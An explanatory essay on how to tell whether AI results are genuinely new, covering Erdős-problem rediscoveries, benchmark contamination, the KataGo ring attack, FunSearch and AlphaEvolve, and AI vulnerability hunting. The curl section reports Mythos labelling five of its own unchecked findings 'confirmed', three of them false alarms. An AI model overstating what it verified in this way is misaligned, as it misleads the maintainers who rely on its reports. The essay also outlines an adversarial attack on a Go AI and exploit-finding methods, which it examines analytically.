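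Chollet suggested another safeguard in 2019. Testers could take a system that had mastered one game and measure how much practice it needed to master related games its developers had never seen. For a program trained on Dota 2, these might be other games of the same genre. Testers could keep changing the games, so developers would gain less from preparing for one format. The best defence of the view is therefore that testers can replace a test once developers have learned to train for it. Any single score still becomes less reliable as it gets older, but this doesn't make controlled testing pointless.

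### Problems without a known answer

Another objection would apply even if nobody had trained for the test. The people who design a puzzle know how to solve it, and other people have solved it before any AI system sees it, so a correct answer may be new to the system and its developers but can't be new to everyone. Such a test could never include a proof that mathematicians had failed to find.

Defenders can reply that the solver doesn't know the answer and has to do the same work whether or not somebody else knows it. A known solution also shows testers that the task is possible, so they can attribute a failure to the system. If a model finds no flaw in a program, by contrast, there may be no flaw to find. The games of ARC-AGI-3 also don't have a single correct sequence of moves, so a system can win in a way that none of the human players tried, although it gets little extra credit for doing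 so.

This is a good defence of the puzzles as a test of learning. It is less convincing as a defence of them as a test of whether a system can make discoveries, because discoveries may require abilities that the puzzles don't test. The designers intended each ARC-AGI-3 game to take a person at most about 20 minutes. A research problem may take years, and the researcher often has to decide which problem is worth solving and what would count as a solution. In its assessment of GPT-6 Astra's result, ARC Prize accepts that its games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals" and lack the complexity of the real world. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

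In 2019, Chollet named the lack of evidence that success on the puzzles predicts success elsewhere as one of ARC's weaknesses. He hoped that a system with human-level results could also do many other things people can do, partly because people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental tasks. But his argument about chess applies here too, because a correlation among people, who all learn in roughly the same way, may not hold for a machine that learned differently. Chollet called his hopes for ARC "highly speculative" and compared them to the hope in the 1970s that a program able to play chess well would need the general abilities people use to play it.

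## New to the designers, to the field or to the training data

An ARC-AGI-3 game is new to the model that plays it, but not to the people who designed it or to the members of the public who tried it first. Novelty is always relative, and people who disagree about whether an AI system found something new are often comparing it with different things. A strategy can be new compared with what the developers expected, everything published in the field (including forgotten work), the system's training data, or the system's own earlier output, for example in practice games.

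### Psychological and historical creativity

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who wrote about creativity in people and computers, distinguished two kinds of creativity. An idea is *psychologically creative*, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and *historically creative*, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. A student who proves Pythagoras's theorem without having seen a proof has a P-creative idea, although people have known such proofs for more than two thousand years. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Boden thought P-creativity mattered more for explaining how minds work, because whether someone is first depends partly on what other people happened to do.

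P-creativity is harder to define for a language model. The idea would have to be missing from the model's training data, and perhaps also from its earlier output. The training data also differs from the field's published record. It may lack an obscure paper, so the model can rediscover a published result without copying it. It may also include unpublished material, such as solutions that a company paid experts to write, so a result could be new to the field but not to the model.

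### Novel and learnable output

Boden also required a creative idea to be valuable, since anyone can produce something new by stringing random words together. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) replace value with something easier to measure, whether an observer can learn from the output. They call a system *open-ended* for an observer if its output stays both novel and learnable.

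Suppose the system produces a series of items X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>3</sub> and so on, which might be research papers or successive versions of a Go program. An observer who has studied the first *t* items tries to predict a later item, X<sub>T</sub>. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the size of the observer's error, and E its average over any randomness in the output. The series is novel if, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some later *T*′ > *T* with

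E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In other words, if the observer stops studying at any point, something even harder to predict is always still to come. The series is learnable if, whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)],

so that studying more of the series always improves the prediction.

For example, a professional who has studied versions 1 to 10 of a Go program might wrongly predict 40% of version 20's moves and 50% of version 30's. The rising error is a sign of novelty. If the player then studies versions 11 to 15 and gets only 35% of version 20's moves wrong, the player is also learning from the series.

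Random static on a television fails this test. Once viewers have learned that every dot is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than the present one. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise can go on surprising viewers, but the earlier kinds don't help them predict the next one.

Whether a strategy is new depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them, but a student of aerospace engineering may find them both novel and learnable. Similarly, the successive versions of AlphaGo were open-ended (both novel and learnable) for professional players, but someone who already knew perfect play would have found none of them novel. A system can also be its own observer. AlphaGo played against itself during training, so it kept facing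 its own discoveries and learning from them.

The definition applies to a continuing series, so it can't be used to judge whether a single move or proof is new. Under it, an item also counts as novel if the observer can't predict it, even if somebody published it decades ago. To find out whether a result is H-creative, someone has to search earlier work.

### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

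The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems scattered across his papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, began collecting them on a website that labels each one open or solved. In October 2025 some OpenAI staff announced progress on these problems, and the label "open" misled them or their readers.

Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, describe the work behind the announcement. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution to every problem labelled open. It found published solutions to ten of them and noteworthy partial progress on ten others.

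The first public description was accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that on 12 October OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck called the model "superhuman at literature search" and explained that it had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. Within days Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, wrote in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". The Decoder reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", because "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

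Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, complains that GPT-5 took answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. The complaint is unfair, because GPT-5 returned references when Sawhney and Sellke asked for them, and the false claim of novelty came from a person who announced the result.

Some of the searches were also hard. Problem 339 appears in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite. The paper that answers problem 515 uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the supporting work is in an earlier paper in German. For a partial result on problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and supplied the easy step that connected the two. Some of the connections it made between a problem and a paper may have been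 new to the field, although its solutions were not.

### Rediscovery or recall

A model may also reproduce a published result without mentioning the source. In the same collection, Guruswami and Gopalan recall asking GPT-5 how many checks an error-correcting code needs to exclude certain patterns in a network of *n* points, a question that had interested them for years. It is fairly easy to show that *n* checks are enough. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments that roughly *n* are also necessary. When the researchers objected, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least *n*/2, rounded down, are necessary. They then worked out for themselves that this number is always enough.

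They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's. When they tried again with GPT-5 Pro, it named Alon's paper. A match this close suggests that GPT-5 had learned the proof in training, although two people can find the same short proof independently.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, looked for such overlaps systematically. In December 2025 they ran an agent called Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 Erdős problems then labelled open. An automatic check rated 212 of its answers as possibly correct. People could grade 200 of these and found that 137 were wrong. Another 50 were correct only if one read the problem in a way Erdős had not intended. That left 13:

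- In five cases, Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution.
- In four, it worked out a correct solution that people later found in the literature.
- In four, it solved all or part of a problem in a way that seems to be new.

The last number was originally nine. It fell as the team searched the literature, consulted outside experts and published its results, and none of the decrease came from mathematical errors. The solution to one problem was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved Erdős's problem. Another problem was a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

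Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning on the four rediscovered solutions to make sure it had not copied them directly. They accept that it may still have absorbed them during training, and warn of "subconscious plagiarism". They also think people may have found the remaining four solutions years ago without considering them worth publishing. The evidence therefore supports at most four new solutions, and that count could fall again.

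Such overlaps are common. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted at least 24 results in a public wiki of AI work on Erdős problems for which people found comparable literature only afterwards. The count uses data up to 30 June 2026.

For other results, no earlier solution has been found so far. After AI systems solved problem 728, the forum participant KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) points out that nobody can rule out that one exists. The argument still closely follows earlier human work, according to Feng and colleagues.

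GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 1196, which took about 80 minutes, is a better example of something new to the field. The mathematician Terence Tao commented that it reveals a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes, random processes whose next step depends only on their present state (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*). An expert's judgment that a connection is new is stronger evidence of novelty than a website's "open" label, because it concerns the method as well as the answer.

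A model can solve a new problem with a method that is already published. The First Proof project tests models on research problems that mathematicians have not published. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that in the project's second batch, models solved several problems by translating a published proof line by line, keeping its terminology and notation without citing it.

### Superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

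Professionals have learned moves from Go programs that were new to the field, but the programs also lose to a strategy that amateurs can learn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started with random settings, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

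The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that examined about 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than any person. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

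The adversary loses to amateurs because it is bad at ordinary Go, but people can copy its trick. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A professional given that head start would normally be almost certain to win.

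As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although many players had used KataGo for years. The weakness probably comes from KataGo's training on games it played against itself. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest that a program that practises only against itself explores too little, because its opponent always has the same strengths and way of reasoning.

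Training on unfamiliar positions did not fully protect KataGo, which suggests that unfamiliarity was only part of the problem. From December 2022, its developers started a small share of its practice games from ring positions. A version from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

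Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- They attacked a May 2024 version of KataGo that had practised many more ring positions. A new adversary won 56% of games, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- They trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The last adversary won 42% of games at the same search setting.
- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it also lost to ring attacks.

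The defences did help in some conditions. In *Iterated adversarial training*, one new attack won 81% of games against the program trained for nine rounds when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Still, people easily see that the attacks are variations on one trick, while a program that had learned to stop one version often lost to the next. As Hughes and colleagues point out, a system can produce novel and learnable output without having explored every part of its problem. So although move 37 was new to professionals, it doesn't show that the same kind of program can cope with positions that are new to it.

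### Testing novelty against the training data

The simplest test is to choose problems whose answers appeared only after the model's training data ends. The argument that zero-days must be genuine discoveries relies on the same idea. But an older answer may exist under another name, as with the Olympiad problem from 2012, and a model with internet access can look up a recent one.

Researchers can also change a known problem's numbers, names or wording so that a memorized answer no longer fits. A large drop in the score suggests that the model relied on details of the original. The Breakout agent had relied on such details, and small changes to the picture ruined its play. A steady score shows only that the model's ability extends to those variants.

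If the training data is public, researchers can search it for *near duplicates* of test questions, which pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) did this for Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looked for the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, and used another language model to judge whether the pairs were equivalent.

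Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one near duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the competition problems from the website CodeForces. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because they searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the much larger amount of text from the first stage. The filters that companies use to remove test questions rarely catch such duplicates, since they mostly match strings of text. The researchers reproduced several published filters, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

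Their most important experiment tested a model on questions that were not in its training data. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on one. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on that half and to 87% on the other. Training on rewritten versions of the questions worked about as well, but training on texts that were only similar in meaning hardly helped. A model can therefore do well on questions it was not trained on because it was trained on others from the same set.

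They then tested a more realistic amount of exposure to rewritten questions. They trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including four rewritten versions of every question in one half of MuSR. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without the rewritten questions. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse.

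This kind of practice didn't improve Olmo 3's score on a different set of detective puzzles, but the model scored close to chance on those anyway, so the comparison is weak. Practice on rewritten MBPP tasks did raise its score on another programming test, from 55% to 67%. Practice on near duplicates can therefore sometimes help a model on other tests.

Another experiment shows that it is hard to tell from a score alone whether a model was trained on leaked answers, because more clean training data can also raise the score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three ways of training the same small model. The model averaged 42% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, 53% after training on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, and 61% after training on 1.2 million clean examples.

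Removing a whole concept from the training data, such as one type of software flaw, would be a stricter test, but only someone who controls the training can run it. Outsiders can't search for duplicates in the data of leading commercial models, because the companies keep it secret. They can ask a model where an answer came from, but Guruswami and Gopalan found that its account may be wrong. By contrast, Olmo 3's data was public, which also let Spiesberger and colleagues find exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic test in it. The developers then corrected the mistake.

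### Six finds and four observers

The table applies the four senses of "new" to finds from this and earlier sections. "Apparently" means that nobody has reported an earlier example.

| Find | New to the developers? | New to the field's record? | New to the training data? | New to the system's own earlier output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Yes | Apparently, in that kind of position | Probably, as far as the human games go | Unknown |
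| The million-point bug in Q\*bert | Yes | Apparently | Yes, since the network learned from no human games | Probably not, since it had practised the game |
| The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw | Yes | Apparently | Probably, though the type of error was not | Unknown |
| The solution to Erdős problem 339 | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5's proof about codes | Yes | No | Probably not | Unknown |
| The ring attack on KataGo | Yes, though they were looking for a weakness | Apparently | Yes, since the adversary learned from no human games | No, since it had practised the attack |

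All six strategies were new to the developers, so that column doesn't distinguish them. The two systems that learned without human examples could not have copied people, but they had practised the task they were tested on. For the language models, the entries in the last two columns depend on records that only the companies have.

### Checking before the announcement

People can search a field's literature before they announce a discovery. After the October 2025 episode, Bloom, Tao and others began posting failed literature searches on the Erdős website. Sawhney and Sellke describe such a search as a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. A failed search is stronger evidence if the searcher, like KoishiChan, has a good record of finding earlier work.

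Test designers can run the same check before they give a problem to a model. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped one after a reviewer found the answer in the literature. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, all still open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem.

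A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a solution is correct, but not that it is new. *Beyond Correctness* warns against treating a theorem as new just because it is missing from Lean's library, since many published results have never been translated into Lean.

It is harder to check whether a result is new to the training data. A company could let independent researchers search the data by meaning without publishing it. For the proof about codes, they could look for Alon's paper and for other texts that contain the same argument. If they found neither, and the model had not searched the internet, the model would deserve credit for rediscovering the proof.

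## Whether the novelty comes from the model, the search or the verifier

A model may contribute little to a new result, even if it proposed it. Mythos, for example, found the OpenBSD flaw in one of many runs, with help from a crash detector. With enough attempts and a reliable check, even a model that guesses poorly will solve some problems. People therefore disagree about how much credit belongs to the model, to the search that selects what to try next, and to the verifier that detects a success. The answer affects what we should expect in the open world, where attempts can take a lot of resources and there is often no verifier.

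### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch is a simple example of a system that generates candidates and checks them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it on the cap set problem. The problem concerns points with *n* coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, where a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the other. With two coordinates there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. With eight there are 6,561 points and far too many possible collections to check.

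The researchers wrote a program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority, skipping any point that would complete a line. They left it to FunSearch to improve one short function, which gives each point its priority. FunSearch repeated four steps:

1. It drew two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. A language model read both and wrote a new version.
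3. The evaluator ran the new version and scored it by the size of the resulting cap set.
4. If the new version worked, FunSearch added it to the database with its score.

FunSearch used about a million samples from the model to find a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses a stronger model and gives it a larger role. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model can rewrite a program of several hundred lines, that it receives the results of earlier attempts and any advice from the user, and that thousands of samples are enough. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.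 The schoolbook method takes 64, and the best comparable earlier method, from 1969, takes 49.

For many of these problems, the model wrote programs that search for a solution, and the evaluator scored each program by the best solution it found in a fixed time. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single call to the model can start a search that uses little compute to go through millions of candidates. This makes it hard to divide credit for a solution between the search that found it and the model that wrote the search.

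### Removing or replacing one part

One way to measure what a part contributes is to take it away. FunSearch's developers did this on a problem related to cap sets, where a complete solution has 3,003 vectors. The full system found a complete solution in two of five runs. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes what happened when they changed one part at a time:

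- With StarCoder, a different language model, none of five runs found a complete solution, though they still found sets large enough to improve on a published record.
- When the model always started from the same program instead of building on earlier successes, every run failed.
- When the model had to write the whole program, without the researchers' outline, every run failed.
- When random changes to the code replaced the language model, no run got past 2,763 vectors, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had designed these random changes with known solutions in mind.

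Five runs are too few to rank the two language models. But the experiment does show that we can't divide the credit between the model and the search into percentages, because the search got stuck without the model and the model failed without the search. We can only measure how much the result changes when we change one part and keep the others the same.

The answer also depends on the task. Novikov and colleagues report that larger models did not help FunSearch, whereas AlphaEvolve performed worse with only a small one. A likely reason is that FunSearch's model had to write only 10 to 20 lines. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model inside AlphaEvolve. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record at a lower total cost. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate solutions.

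*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler search methods on nine mathematical problems, using the same model family, $20 budget and verifier. One method asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best. It did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring high scores, and did at least as well on six. These counts include two problems on which every method reached the same value, and the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Still, the results suggest that an elaborate search adds little on many such problems when the model is good.

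How people set up the problem mattered more. On one of the nine problems, where a lower value is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt mattered too. With it, ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs, but with minimal advice it did so in only one of three.

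Georgiev and colleagues saw the same effect when AlphaEvolve looked for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. After they told it only how small a set was possible, it immediately found much better solutions than before and eventually matched that size. People therefore contribute to these results even when they don't suggest a solution.

Much of the evolutionary search may also consist of routine adjustments. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems. They took mathematical programs from the middle of runs and used a standard numerical method to adjust only the constants. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score of the entire run within 24 evaluations. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

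These findings mean the later search deserves less credit, but the structure of each program still came from the model and the earlier search. Pelleriti and colleagues also took the prompts that had led to 36 record scores and ran each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. The records were probably not pure luck, then, although a program that scores 76% as high may be worse than the one the model started from.

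### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

The best evidence that the novelty comes from the model is a set of experiments in which Anthropic gave the same task to models of different ability. Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

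A second comparison covered about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once per entry point and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program).

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
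| Crashes at levels 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Complete control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as the other model, but only Mythos gained complete control. Extra runs can't explain this gap, since both models had one run per entry point, though Mythos may have used more computation in each run. A modern agent also directs much of its own search during a run, so a better model may succeed partly by searching better.

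### How success grows with attempts

A weak model can make up for a low success rate by trying more often, but this becomes very expensive when a solution requires several rare steps. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose a strong model gets each step right 50% of the time and a weak model 5% of the time. If a solution needs three correct steps in the same attempt, the strong model succeeds 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and the weak model 0.0125% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

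| Steps needed in one attempt | Strong model: attempts for a 99% chance | Weak model: attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 90 |
| 2 | 17 | 1,840 |
| 3 | 35 | About 36,800 |

If the weak model costs a hundredth as much per attempt, it is cheaper overall for a one-step solution, costs about the same as the strong model for a two-step solution, and costs about ten times as much for a three-step solution. If complete control takes more steps than a minor crash, this would explain why Mythos's lead was much larger for complete control.

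A verifier that recognizes each correct step can make up for a weak model, because the search can keep the first step and work on the second. Ninety attempts at each of the three steps, or 270 in all, then give the weak model a 97% chance of getting all three right. Georgiev and colleagues used this kind of partial credit on a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch. AlphaEvolve did better and worked faster with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with a count of the pairs that touched, because the distance score rewarded near misses. The crash detector gave no partial credit for the OpenBSD flaw, since the machine crashed only when every condition held at once. A model that can read the code and reason about each condition separately depends less on partial credit from the verifier.

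Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it always gets a step wrong, further attempts won't help. More attempts also produce more false positives unless a verifier can reject them.

### Small models and the FreeBSD flaw

AISLE, the security company that found the OpenSSL flaws, used another of Mythos's finds to argue that the surrounding system matters more than the model. FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, had a 17-year-old flaw in a function that copied data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave this function to eight small or cheap models. All eight detected the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its internal numbers at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text). The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only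 one of the eight explained it fully.

Critics replied that choosing the right function was already much of the work of finding a flaw. Fort had also told the models that the function handled network data whose length the sender controlled. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt asked them to consider what happens when the byte numbers wrap around, which is the central idea behind the flaw. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not test whether small models could find the flaws by themselves.

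A reader then noticed that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired function. Fort tested six models three times each and found that most of them did the same. A model that flags nearly all code as vulnerable will also flag code with real flaws, so the perfect score was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

Three follow-ups tested the models with less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. In *System Over Model*, Fort presents a scanner that runs a cheap model on every file in a project. The model describes what the file does, looks for flaws, then reviews its own findings several times. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* independently tested this scanner with two small models on about 50 FreeBSD files.

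| Test | What the models received | Success on the FreeBSD flaw | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort's first test | The faulty function, with context | 8 of 8 models | 12 of 18 runs on the repaired function |
| Semgrep | The whole file | Main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Not measured |
| Fort's scanner | The whole file, in three stages | 13 of 18 runs | 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files, using Fort's scanner | 0 of 2 initial runs | 29 of 30 findings in one run |

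Semgrep's results support the critics. When the company showed the models only the faulty function, the three leading commercial ones recognized the kind of error in all 24 runs. When given the whole file containing the OpenBSD flaw, the models identified the right function as their main finding in only one of 40 runs, and never explained the flaw completely. But eight runs per model are too few to rule out a modest success rate. A model that finds a flaw in one of ten attempts on average has about a 43% chance of missing it eight times in a row. By comparison, Mythos had about a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

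Fort's scanner shows that cheap models can find some real flaws without anyone telling them where to look. It examined about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code and produced hundreds of findings. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 that looked most promising and reported several genuine bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The team's scans and tests cost under $100 in total. But the scanner's prompts included worked examples of common memory errors, which supplied some expertise that a stronger model might not need. Fort expects this approach to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE has found, and does not report that the scanner rediscovered the flaw in OpenBSD.

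The low false-alarm rate in Fort's test of the scanner is also misleading, because it counts only how often a model reported the FreeBSD flaw after it was fixed, not the model's other false reports. In the independent trial, one run produced 30 findings, of which only one was a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw.

The two initial misses in that trial were partly bad luck. One model had hallucinated a safety check, but it found the flaw in all 17 later scans of the same file. The other had found the flaw and then dismissed it during the review, but it accepted it in 11 of 14 further reviews. The author then added a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw. This stage cut the 30 findings to five and kept the real FreeBSD flaw in all five tests. Better checking can therefore make a weak model much more useful, though a person still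 had to examine the remaining findings.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to sell or promote. Anthropic sells access to its models, while AISLE sells a system that works with any company's models. Semgrep sells code scanning and recommends conventional tools for selecting the code that models examine, and the person who writes clearbluejar teaches a course on building such systems. Published prompts and code are therefore more useful than the slogans. AISLE released its transcripts and its scanner, which let outsiders find the hints and measure the false alarms.

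### Changing only the model, or only the harness

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which appears in both whole-file tests, reported the FreeBSD flaw as its main finding in two of eight runs with Semgrep's simple prompt, but detected it in all three runs with AISLE's scanner. This suggests that the harness matters, but the comparison is rough because the scanner could report several findings, while Semgrep gave full credit only for the main one.

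Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, describes a similar test in a 2026 post for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. He built a harness in which one agent directs several others and keeps a written record of what they have tried. It reproduced the OpenBSD flaw using Claude models and some guidance from him. When he replaced the Claude models with GLM 5.1, a model anyone can download, the system found a previously unknown 18-year-old flaw in another program. Because the program changed along with the model, the result doesn't show that the two models are equally good, though Provos presents it as a change of model only. A smaller model could not operate the harness at all. He concludes that the quality of the model "sets the floor" for what the harness can achieve.

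A fair test would run a strong model and a weak model in each of two harnesses, one simple and one more elaborate, with the same budget and verifier throughout. If the strong model did better in both harnesses, that would be good evidence that the novelty comes from the model. If the weak model in the elaborate harness matched the strong model in the simple one, that would strongly support AISLE's argument. Results might differ between flaws that require one insight and flaws that require several, so researchers should report them separately.

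The programs should contain flaws that neither the models nor the researchers know about, so that nobody can choose the right file or add a helpful hint. The researchers should also count false alarms and the hours people spend checking them. They would need to run the test once with equal numbers of attempts and once with equal spending, because a cheap model can lose when attempts are equal but win when spending is equal.

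## New examples of known kinds, or new kinds

Even when a model deserves most of the credit for finding a flaw, people may have known about that type of flaw for decades. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, objected in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026) that AI tools find the usual kinds of error and only add new instances of them. He wrote that his project had never seen an AI report a vulnerability "of a novel kind or something totally new".

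Stenberg considers the tools much better than any earlier kind of code analyser, partly because they can detect when code doesn't do what the comment beside it describes, or when it breaks the rules of an internet protocol. His objection concerns only the type of flaw they find.

### One vulnerability in curl

Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to open-source projects, but Stenberg's access was delayed, so someone else ran the model on curl and sent him the results on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code. Mythos reported five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities, a word that amused Stenberg because the model had done the confirming itself. His security team spent several hours on them and reached a different result:

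- One was a real vulnerability of low severity, which the team planned to fix in a June release.
- Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described.
- One was an ordinary bug with no consequences for security.

Mythos also reported about twenty other bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, since he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had.

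The small number of finds is weak evidence about Mythos's ability because curl was an unusually hard target. Its developers had tested it with fuzzers for years, and other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg accepts that those earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

The scan was also poorly suited to finding a new kind of flaw, because it looked for variants of past vulnerabilities on curl's own list, which would mostly be familiar types. But Anthropic searched OpenBSD and FFmpeg without specifying a type of flaw, and the errors it found were familiar too.

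### How often people find a new kind

One reply to Stenberg is that most human experts also find new instances of known kinds of error. AI scanners probably found little more than a dozen of the 188 vulnerabilities curl had published by May 2026. People and older tools found most of the others, and they presumably found the same kinds of error repeatedly, which is how those kinds became established.

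We can't learn much from a few hundred finds if new kinds are rare. If one in every 5,000 vulnerabilities that people discover is of a new kind, an equally inventive AI system would still have a 94% chance of finding no new kind among 300 vulnerabilities. At the same rate, we would expect about 26 of the 129,000 flaws that Project Glasswing had verified by October to be of a new kind. Classifying those flaws carefully would therefore be a much better test than the curl scan.

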